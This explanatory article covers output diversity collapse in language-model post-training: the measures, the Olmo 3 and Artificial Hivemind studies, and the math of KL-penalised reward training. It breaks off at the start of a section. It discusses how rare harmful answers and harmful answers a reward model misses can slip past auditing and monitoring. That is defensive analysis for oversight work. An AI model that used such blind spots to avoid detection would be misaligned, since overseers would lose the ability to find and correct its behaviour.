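# Output diversity collapse after post-training and what it means for oversight

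## What is output diversity collapse, and how is it measured?

Output diversity collapse is a large loss of variety in a language model's answers during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. A base model has only been trained to predict text. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline some requests. When asked the same question sixteen times, a base model tends to give varied answers, while the finished assistant often gives the same answer in different words. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed one family of open models through every stage and found that the finished assistants kept a little over a third of the base model's diversity of meaning. "Model collapse" is a different problem, in which models decay because they are trained on text generated by other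 models.

Some of this narrowing is intended. Post-training is meant to make desirable answers reliable and undesirable ones rare, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, but the same pressure can also make legitimate alternatives less likely. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compared model outputs with human-written ones and found both effects. The models' code leaned towards correct and efficient solutions, which is welcome, but their book reviews were overwhelmingly positive even for books that had divided readers. Casual users rarely notice the sameness because each answer looks good by itself and the pattern shows only across many, which the web essay *Generative AI mode collapse* gives as one reason the problem persists.

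Output diversity matters for auditing a model (examining its behaviour before or after release), red-teaming it (searching for inputs that make it fail) and monitoring it (watching its outputs in use). If nearly all of a model's answers to a prompt are alike, a single sample is a better guide to what the model usually does, but a harmful answer that has become rare may still be possible and harder to find. Few studies measure diversity and harm on the same models, so much of the argument that diversity collapse helps or hinders oversight is inference.

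### How one prompt yields many answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt x and the tokens written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step until the answer ends. The probability of a complete answer y is the product of the probabilities along the way:

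p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A prompt determines a probability distribution over the model's possible answers, and the answer a user sees is one sample from it. Output diversity is how much repeated samples differ.

Many different strings of words come to the same thing. Adding up the probabilities of all answers with the same meaning or behaviour gives the weight of that group, and a group that carries a share of the probability is a mode. The elicitation probability of a behaviour is the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt shows it. The low-probability end of the distribution is its tail. (Users' prompts have a tail too, made up of the requests that hardly anyone sends.)

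Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasp nest, and the model's answers fall into four kinds. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Kind of answer | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Call a pest controller | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| Spray the nest at dusk | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Leave it until winter | 0.2 | 0.009 |
| Pour petrol on it and light it | 0.1 | 0.001 |
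| Entropy, in nats | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| Effective number of answers | 3.6 | 1.2 |

Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, is the standard measure of spread. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when the answers are equally likely. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat. The exponential of entropy, e^H, is the effective number of answers, meaning the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy. Post-training reduces the model's effective number of answers from between three and four to little more than one. The dangerous answer appears in both columns, but its elicitation probability falls from one in ten to one in a thousand.

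Two settings change these odds without changing the model. Temperature, T, replaces each token probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A high temperature flattens the distribution and a low one sharpens it. If each of the four answers were a single token, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 after post-training would increase the petrol answer's probability from 0.001 to about 0.025, while lowering the temperature to 0.5 would reduce it to about one in a million. The other setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, all four answers can be sampled before post-training, but only the pest controller answer can be sampled afterwards, so the petrol answer would never appear, however many samples were drawn.

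In real answers, the cut applies at each of many tokens, so the effect is less tidy, but a diversity figure still describes a model together with its sampling settings. Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 to keep the comparison fair, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.

### The stages of post-training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. Training raises the probability of each example, token by token.

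The next stage, preference training, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a reward model by training the language model directly on the pairs to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

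Many recent pipelines add a further round of reinforcement learning in which a program supplies the reward, for instance by checking the answer to a mathematics problem or running code. Karouzos and colleagues studied the open Olmo 3 family, whose main assistants went through SFT, DPO and this kind of reinforcement learning, in that order.

### Token entropy, wording and meaning

Writers on the subject use "entropy" and "diversity" for at least three quantities, which can move separately.

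Token entropy is the model's uncertainty about the next token, averaged over an answer. Variety of wording is how much the sampled texts differ as strings. Variety of meaning is how much they differ in content, and its usual measure is semantic entropy: sort the samples into groups of equal meaning, take each group's share, and apply the entropy formula to the shares. If all the samples mean the same thing, semantic entropy is zero. (Its best-known use is as a detector of wrong answers.)

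*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) describes ten sampled answers to the question of what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The wording differed, but every answer was that the seeds pass through harmlessly. A model can therefore be quite uncertain about which word comes next even when all its sampled answers mean the same thing.

Token entropy can also be low when semantic entropy is high. For example, a model might give a hundred-token answer that opens with "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, with every later token nearly certain. Its token entropy is about 0.007 nats, because the one uncertain choice is averaged over a hundred tokens. Its semantic entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as a fair coin flip. Someone who looked only at token entropy would think the model nearly always gives the same answer, when it says "Yes" half the time and "No" the other half.

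Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning can differ greatly. On TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions built around common misconceptions, Liu found 322 where a post-trained model's ten answers varied in wording but were all grouped as having the same meaning. On fiction prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that a score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base Olmo 3 model to 0.80 in the finished reasoning model, while a score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The training stages may also affect wording and meaning differently. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on diversity in token predictions and diversity in finished outputs.

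### The measures and their blind spots

**Distinct n-grams** measure how varied the wording is in a set of answers. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the measure counts how many different ones appear. Long texts repeat themselves more, so researchers usually divide the count by the number of distinct n-grams expected if each n-gram in the same amount of text were drawn at random from the vocabulary, then average the result over n from 1 to 5. The measure takes little compute and needs no second model. However, it doesn't account for meaning, so sixteen paraphrases of "call a pest controller" score as diverse, while "light it" and "do not light it" score as nearly the same.

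**Embedding distance** is the most common measure of diversity in meaning. A separate network, the embedding model, turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers, so 0 means no measured difference between them. In the wasp example, if the similarity were 1 for answers of the same kind and 0 for answers of different kinds, the expected score would be the chance that two sampled answers differ in kind, which is 0.70 before post-training and 0.06 after.

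However, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) advise against using average distance, having tested 21 measures on collections of controlled diversity in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. Following an older scheme from outside the field, they divide diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). Several other measures tracked all three better than average distance, whose agreement with the true ordering was roughly half as strong on real text as on simulated data. Results also varied with the embedding model, and a model built to capture style failed to capture differences in meaning. Each collection held 10,000 sentences, so the ranking of measures may not carry over exactly to sixteen answers to one prompt.

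In the wasp example, post-training changed only the balance. The variety stayed at four, and the disparity stayed the same.

**Contradiction scores** come from a natural language inference classifier, which judges whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, researchers subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication. They then average the results over all pairs and subtract that average from one. A score of 0 means that the answers imply each other, 1 that they are logically unrelated, and anything above 1 that they contradict each other on balance. The measure detects opposite advice given in similar words, which embeddings can place close together. It cannot distinguish a real range of views from incoherence, a limitation Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge in their results on contested topics. The classifiers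 are also trained on single sentences, so they are less suited to long answers, and the scores are not meaningful for code.

**The Vendi Score** (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) extends the effective number of answers to cases where answers are partly alike. For N answers, it is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the N × N table of similarities between answers, divided by N. A score of m means that the set is as diverse as m completely dissimilar answers, so the score ranges from 1, when all the answers are identical, to N, when they have nothing in common. If the answers fall into groups, with identical answers within each group and nothing in common between groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares. For the shares in the wasp example, the score is 3.6 before and 1.2 after.

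The score's main weakness for oversight is that it weights each answer by how common it is. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) gives an example in which a collection has four classes, some of them very rare, but scores only about 3. The effect is stronger in the wasp example, where deleting the petrol answer lowers the effective number after post-training only from 1.17 to 1.16. A developer would therefore report practically the same diversity whether they had removed the dangerous answer or only made it rare.

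Pasarkar and Dieng's remedy is a family of scores with a parameter, the order q, that sets how much rare items count. At order 0 every kind counts equally, and the wasp example scores 4 both before and after post-training. At infinite order only the most common kind counts, and the score falls from 2.5 to 1.03. Low orders help only with answers that have been sampled, though, and sixteen draws from the post-trained model would include the petrol answer about 1.6 per cent of the time. Researchers also often compute the Vendi Score from the same embeddings as the average distance, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation.

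**The single-cluster rate** is the share of prompts on which all sampled answers fall into one meaning group. It is easy to understand and identifies the prompts where semantic entropy is zero. For the wasp question, the chance that ten samples all agree is about one in 9,000 before post-training and 74 per cent after. But a prompt with two groups counts the same as one with ten, and a prompt whose samples all fall into one group can still have, as here, 3 per cent of its probability on other answers.

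The single-cluster rate, the share of questions whose sampled answers all fall into one cluster, also depends heavily on how the researcher decides that two answers mean the same. Liu's main rule merges answers that share enough pairs of adjacent letters, so it really tests wording. It gave a rate of 40 per cent on TruthfulQA, while grouping by embeddings gave 79 per cent. Changing the threshold moved the first figure between 28 and 55 per cent and the second between 60 and 92 per cent. On a subset of 200 questions, the letter-pair rule gave 28.5 per cent, while requiring each answer to imply the other gave between 6 and 9 per cent. Liu attributes that low figure to the rule's strictness, since two answers with the same core and different supporting details do not imply each other. That is plausible, but the embedding rule may likewise be too loose. The rate also depends on answer length.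 On 50 questions, letting answers run to 200 tokens instead of 40 cut it from 32 per cent to 8 per cent, partly because longer texts overlap less under the letter-pair rule. Single-cluster rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and the measure is safest for comparing two models under the same rule and at the same answer length.

### Early history

The topic came to wide notice in November 2022 with *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post by a researcher at Conjecture about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time. When asked whether bugs are real, the model repeatedly gave nearly the same evasive paragraph. When asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97. An older base model, davinci, gave far more varied answers to both prompts. The name "mode collapse" came from image generators, which had a similar fault.

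People disagreed from the start about which stage of training causes the collapse. The post's original title wrongly attributed it to RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that OpenAI had trained the model by another method that used the same human feedback data. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, described that method as fine-tuning on highly rated samples. It found stronger collapse in that model than in RLHF models, and noted cases where RLHF models had higher entropy than base models.

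The first controlled study followed a year later. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained models with 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much less varied than the SFT model's in distinct n-grams and embedding distance, but contradiction scores showed no meaningful difference. RLHF summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike, which suggests the model had drifted towards one style regardless of the input. In early tests on general instructions, the researchers found no meaningful difference in diversity, and they suspected this was because their measures suit short texts better than long ones. The study compared RLHF with SFT, so it did not show how much variety SFT had already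 removed from the base model.

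## How much diversity does post-training remove, and at which stage?

Post-training removed about two-thirds of the base model's diversity of meaning in the Olmo 3 family, the most closely documented case. In other families, the loss ranges from almost none to severe. Researchers disagree about which stage causes most of the loss, partly because they measure diversity differently and partly because training recipes differ.

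### The Olmo 3 study

Olmo 3's developers publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage of training. This let Karouzos and colleagues compare 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, from three lines of training that started from the same base model.

The Think line produces a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data contained about 2.3 million worked answers from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line produces a model that answers directly. Its SFT started from the Think model after its SFT stage and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. For the six RL-Zero models, the developers skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

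The researchers tested every checkpoint on 15 tasks, covering summaries, code, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and contested topics. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and the researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6. For the Think models, they compared only the final answers, not the reasoning. The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score.

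| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93 |

The average distance between two answers to the same prompt fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished Think model and 0.11 in the finished Instruct model. The Vendi Score, which measures the effective number of distinct answers, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8, out of a possible 16. The base model was slightly more varied at its recommended settings, so these figures slightly understate the loss.

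Wording became more varied on most tasks, even as content became less varied. Between the base model and the finished Think model, the score for distinct n-grams rose on ten of the 15 tasks, and its average rose from 0.43 to 0.58. The score fell on news summaries from the XSum dataset and on four mathematics and programming tasks.

The averages combine tasks with very different losses of diversity. The Think model kept 62 per cent of the base model's diversity on geometry problems but only 20 per cent on XSum. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics, both assistants kept 22 per cent.

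The Instruct line's SFT stage started from a model that had already lost 62 per cent of its diversity. This second round of SFT restored some of the lost diversity, a median of 40 per cent across tasks, and the table shows the net result. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the broader data, though they accept that retraining a narrowed model may also have an effect. Later stages sometimes increased diversity too. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO added 21 per cent of the base model's diversity to the Instruct line before reinforcement learning removed 37 per cent.

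The researchers also tested whether reasoning before answering was narrowing the Think model's answers. They suppressed the reasoning and reported that diversity did not recover on any task. Their figures support this on 12 of the 15 tasks, but not on summaries. For summaries of Reddit posts, embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Quality also fell. A judge model preferred the summaries to human-written references 12.5 per cent of the time, down from 38 per cent, so some of the recovered variety was probably bad summarising. On the other tasks, the result suggests that the narrowing lies in the model's weights and does not depend on the reasoning format.

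The RL-Zero models kept the base model's variety partly because training had changed them less, and they were much weaker assistants than Think and Instruct. They solved between 50 and 61 per cent of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, against 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct. A judge model chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time, compared with 97 per cent for Think and Instruct.

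### Errors removed and correct answers lost

A model's answers also become more alike when it stops making mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a loss of good alternatives by calculating diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, first for all 16 answers and then for only the correct ones. If diversity falls by the same amount both times, the model has lost variety among its correct answers. If it falls only in the first calculation, the model has mainly stopped producing varied errors.

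The two extremes were IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions, and HumanEval, which asks for short Python programs.

| Embedding distance | All answers | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, base model | 0.349 | 0.333 |
| IFEval, Instruct | 0.154 | 0.155 |
| HumanEval, base model | 0.411 | 0.123 |
| HumanEval, Instruct | 0.093 | 0.091 |

On IFEval, the base model's correct answers were nearly as varied as its answers overall, and post-training halved that variety. The researchers calculated that 83 per cent of the loss remained among correct answers. On HumanEval, most of the base model's variety came from programs that didn't work, and under 10 per cent of the loss remained among correct programs. For mathematics, the share was 57 to 64 per cent.

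These shares are less exact than they look. For MBPP, another set of programming problems, the paper's text gives 38 per cent, but the averages in its table imply about 62 per cent. The same table implies more than 90 per cent for IFEval. IFEval has the highest share and HumanEval the lowest in both the text and the table. The HumanEval result is also based on few problems, because fewer than a fifth of the base model's programs were correct.

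Embeddings made for prose may also miss differences between programs. When the researchers directly compared the structure of MBPP programs that passed their tests, the average difference fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in the Think model. Programmers would notice that loss of variety.

The method needs answers that a program can mark right or wrong, so it cannot break down the loss of diversity on stories or contested topics. The Think model kept only 37 per cent of the base model's diversity on stories and 22 per cent on contested topics.

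### Why majority voting made TruthfulQA results worse

Majority voting draws several answers to a question and returns the most common one. It works when errors are scattered and correct answers agree. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 per cent, but the Think model's only from 93.0 to 93.4 per cent. The Think model had little room to improve, so algebra gives a fairer comparison. There, an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning suppressed both scored about 49 per cent before voting. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model and 7 points for the Think model, whose correct answers were about half as varied.

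On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, voting lowered accuracy for every model. Voting selects the most common answer, whether or not it is correct. If a model gives the true answer in 20 per cent of samples and a popular myth in 60 per cent, the true answer will rarely win a vote among 16 samples.

Karouzos and colleagues argue that diversity collapse amplifies the error in such cases. The principle is sound, but their TruthfulQA figures are weak evidence for it. Voting also lowered the base model's score, from 10.0 to 8.6 per cent, and the largest drop, four points, was in an RL-Zero model that had kept nearly all its diversity. The final Instruct model lost only 0.1 points.

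On these questions, post-training had a clearer effect on the chance that at least one of the 16 sampled answers was correct, which fell from 28.5 per cent in the base model to 19.3 per cent in Think and 19.6 per cent in Instruct.

### Single-cluster rates in other families

Liu compared several model families on the first 200 TruthfulQA questions, drawing ten answers to each at temperature 1. The table uses the letter-pair rule, which tests wording more than meaning.

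| Model | Single-cluster rate (%) | Average number of groups, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0 | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruct | 28.5 | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.0 | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 1.5 | 8.63 |
| Mistral-7B after SFT and DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0 | 8.01 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 1.0 | 7.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.0 | 9.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT (Tulu-3) | 0.0 | 9.02 |
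| Finished Tulu-3 | 0.5 | 9.31 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, instruct | 5.5 | 7.27 |

The Qwen3-14B base model gave only one group of answers on two questions, and post-training raised that number to 57. The final Tulu-3 model had only one such question, and its average number of groups was statistically indistinguishable from its base model's. Mistral's instruct model had the same single-group rate as the Qwen base model but noticeably fewer groups per question, so a model with a low single-group rate may still have lost diversity.

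Liu's test with longer answers showed that the figure for Qwen overstates how often full-length answers would agree. All the models in the table had the same 40-token limit, so comparisons between them are more reliable than any single rate. But a model that usually opens with the same sentence would still look more uniform than one that varies its opening and then makes the same point each time.

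The Qwen comparison also cannot show which stage reduced diversity, because Qwen's developers have not released a checkpoint from between SFT and the later training. Liu's evidence about stages comes from the Zephyr and Tulu-3 models, where the effects were far smaller.

### Why the two studies blame different stages

Liu concludes that DPO drives the collapse and that SFT largely preserves diversity, but Karouzos and colleagues find that SFT causes by far the largest loss in the Think line. These results conflict less than they appear to.

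Liu's conclusion depends heavily on the measure used. In the Zephyr models, the single-cluster rate rose from 1.5 to 4.0 per cent during DPO, or from three questions to eight. The average number of clusters fell by 0.65 during SFT and by 0.62 during DPO, so on that measure the two stages contributed about equally. If SFT cut the answers to a question from ten clusters to two, and DPO cut them from two to one, the single-cluster rate would rise only during DPO, even though SFT had removed most of the clusters.

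Token entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, so DPO reduced uncertainty about the next token by more than twice as much as SFT did.

The training recipes also differed. On TruthfulQA, the dataset Liu used, Olmo's Think line lost 66 per cent of the base model's diversity at SFT and 13 per cent at DPO, while the Instruct line lost 8 per cent at SFT and 48 per cent at DPO. The larger loss can therefore come at either stage, even with the same questions, measure and base model. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little diversity left to remove in the Think line because SFT had already removed so much. They link the early loss to the two-teacher data, but the two lines differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

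A third set of measurements shows how much the results depend on whether diversity is measured in wording or in meaning. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) sampled Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 models 50 times on each of 100 open-ended prompts and calculated the average similarity of the responses' embeddings, so a higher figure means less diversity.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
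|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues emphasise that answers were already very similar after SFT. Yet in the smaller Tulu model, DPO cut the average distance between answers by about a third, from 0.29 to 0.20. Liu found almost no collapse in Tulu-3 at 8 billion parameters when grouping short factual answers by their letters. The two studies also used different prompts, so the difference in measures may not explain the whole gap, but Tulu's low single-cluster rate is poor evidence that its answers stayed varied in meaning.

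Knowing that a developer used SFT or DPO is therefore not enough to predict how varied a model's answers will be. The training data, the order of the stages and the prompts also affect diversity, so an auditor would have to measure it directly.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its re-evaluation

The 100 open-ended prompts came from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of sameness among chatbots. It collected real user requests with many reasonable answers, such as writing a motto or a product description. It tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail, drawing 50 answers per prompt from each at temperature 1. The study measured how similar the answers were, but it can't show how much diversity post-training removed because it didn't compare models before and after post-training.

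In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. In the study's best-known example, the 25 models wrote metaphors about time, which formed two main clusters on a two-dimensional plot, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

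For scale, Jiang and colleagues noted that randomly paired answers to different prompts had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that this comparison is too easy. An answer about a religion and an answer about oxygen differ in topic and vocabulary, so almost any two answers to the same prompt will look similar beside them. (In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs only as a reference for the scale.)

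For a stricter comparison, the re-evaluation measured the similarity between pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues identified such pairs in two ways, using responses from 43 of the original study's models. One method grouped the answers by their embeddings, and the other had a language model label each answer's main idea. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second. Between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8, so a high similarity score does not show that two answers share an idea.

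Models repeat ideas more than the shared prompt alone would explain, but by a much smaller margin than the first comparison suggested. In the original study, 61 per cent of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 similarity even with min-p, a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate among pairs with different ideas.

The evidence that different models converge on similar answers is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each prompt and found that they came from about eight different models on average. The number would be one if every model had its own distinct answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that it would be about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Nobody has measured what it would be for 25 independent and varied writers.

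The river metaphor for time was even more dominant than the description of two clusters, river and weaver, implied. In the original responses that Schaeffer and colleagues obtained, a river appeared in 90.2 per cent and a weaver in 3.3 per cent. In 750 new metaphors from 15 more recent models, the shares were 80.5 and 13.6 per cent. The answers formed one dominant group with many rare alternatives. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics tested, which made it an unusually favourable example for showing low diversity.

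The rare alternatives matter for oversight because they appeared without special prompting. However, many came from five models that tended to answer with a list of metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85 per cent used a river, and the effective number of ideas was 1.86. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether each model had its own set of rare alternatives.

Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers. "Time is a river" is an old metaphor, and a model could repeat it often because people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses in a small pilot but set the results aside because they suspected that language models had written most of the responses.

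### Traces of the same preferences in base models

Fortier and colleagues argue that post-training reveals and strengthens preferred answers that the base model already has. If post-training created the sameness instead, a base model should show little sign of it. They tested this on metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope.

Their simplest experiment changed only the prompt. When asked to complete "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same prompt, the model compared time to a river in 87 per cent of its answers. With the same prompt, the base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85 and 76 per cent of theirs.

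Example metaphors in the prompt had a similar effect, and their familiarity mattered. Llama chose a river 82 per cent of the time after three well-known metaphors on other subjects, but only 27 per cent of the time after three less conventional ones. In the second case, it spread most of its other answers over 26 different comparisons.

In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other topics. None of these metaphors used the comparisons under study, yet the model's favourite comparison for each of the five topics still made up an average of 39 per cent of answers. Adding one training example per topic that used the favourite raised its share to 69 per cent. When the researchers added one implausible food metaphor per topic, such as time as a sandwich, the favourite's share was 32 per cent, and the model did not adopt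 the food comparisons.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. Their follow-up limits that claim, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times in the training data. Commercial SFT datasets can contain millions of examples, often with many in a similar style, so a test with one example per topic is weak evidence of what a model can learn from them.

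These results are consistent with the Olmo 3 figures but make them harder to interpret. A base model's diversity depends strongly on how the prompt frames the task. A bare prompt doesn't specify who is writing or for whom, while a cheerful opening makes the rest of the text likely to resemble an assistant's reply. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from post-training making the model consistently use a style of answer that the base model could already produce. This is an inference, as neither study measured how much of the loss the effect explains.

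It is unlikely to explain everything. Favourites sometimes changed during training. For example, the Olmo 3 base model preferred a thief under the assistant prompt, but the published examples from its post-trained versions all use a river. Average similarity also kept rising after SFT in all four models that Fortier and colleagues followed. The prompts that produced the most uniform answers after SFT remained almost the same through later stages, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99, so later training mostly strengthened a pattern already present after SFT.

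### Model size and newer chatbots

Larger models were slightly more uniform in both families that Fortier and colleagues tested. After SFT, average similarity was 0.812 in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model and 0.790 in the 7-billion one. For Tulu, the figures were 0.732 at 70 billion parameters and 0.706 at 8 billion. The difference between sizes was at most 0.026 at any stage, while DPO alone raised the smaller Tulu model's similarity by 0.096. Liu's most uniform model, Qwen3-14B, was also the largest in that comparison, but its family and training differed from the others', so size may not explain the result.

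There is little sign that newer chatbots give more varied answers than older ones. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and found an average similarity of 0.805 between a model's own answers to the same prompt. This is close to what Jiang and colleagues reported for older models, but the comparison is rough because the newer test used only metaphors.

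Researchers led by the University of Copenhagen asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 wordings for each topic, and extracted around 70 million claims from the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the most varied information, but it was still at least 18.7 per cent less varied than a Google search, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). Because the wording of the questions changed, this result describes the range of information that many users would receive. A model could do well on this measure while giving nearly the same answer every time to any one prompt.

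## Why does post-training narrow outputs, and can it make an output impossible?

Post-training narrows outputs partly because reward-based training turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. In theory, the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps every answer possible, however badly it scores, but some answers may become too unlikely for anyone ever to see. The training data can also narrow outputs, because example answers for SFT may come from only a few sources and people who compare answers tend to favour familiar text.

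### The optimum of reward training with a KL penalty

For each prompt, RLHF trains the model to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The sum runs over all possible answers y to the prompt x. The model in training gives each answer probability π(y | x), and the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage, gives it π₀(y | x). The reference is usually the model after SFT, so "old probability" below usually means that model's probability, not the base model's. The reward r(x, y) is the answer's score, and the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is Σ π(y | x) ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

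Both terms are averages over the trained model's answers, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y | x) ln[π(y | x) / (π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β))]

The product π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because its total over all answers, Z(x), need not be one. Dividing by Z(x) gives a distribution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective equals β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), where π* gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Training cannot change the first term, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to control theory in the 2000s and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

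Z(x) cancels when comparing two answers, so their new ratio is their old ratio times exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

### Two examples at β = 0.1

Suppose the reference model splits its probability 60:40 between two acceptable answers, and the reward model scores the first 0.2 higher, perhaps because of its tone. With β at 0.1, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The split becomes about 92:8, and the effective number of answers falls from 1.96 to 1.33.

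Now suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 5 per cent and scores 1.0 lower than the acceptable answers that make up the rest. Its odds shrink by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Its probability falls to about 2 in a million, but not to zero.

The table repeats both calculations for a stronger and a weaker penalty.

| β | Split between acceptable answers (60:40 before) | Harmful answer (5% before) |
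|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65:35 | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 92:8 | about 2 in a million |
| 0.01 | second answer at about 1 in 700 million | about 2 in 10⁴⁵ |

Lowering β suppresses the harmful answer, but it also removes nearly all the probability of an acceptable answer that scores slightly lower. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that setting, if two answers start out equally likely, a score difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

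These calculations assume that the reward model gives harmful answers low scores. If one in a hundred of the harmful answers instead scores as well as an acceptable one, those answers keep a combined probability of about 5 in 10,000 at the optimum, roughly 200 times that of all the other harmful answers together. Most of the harmful answers produced after training would then be ones that the reward model cannot detect, and an auditor who searched with the same reward model would miss them too.

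### When a probability can reach zero

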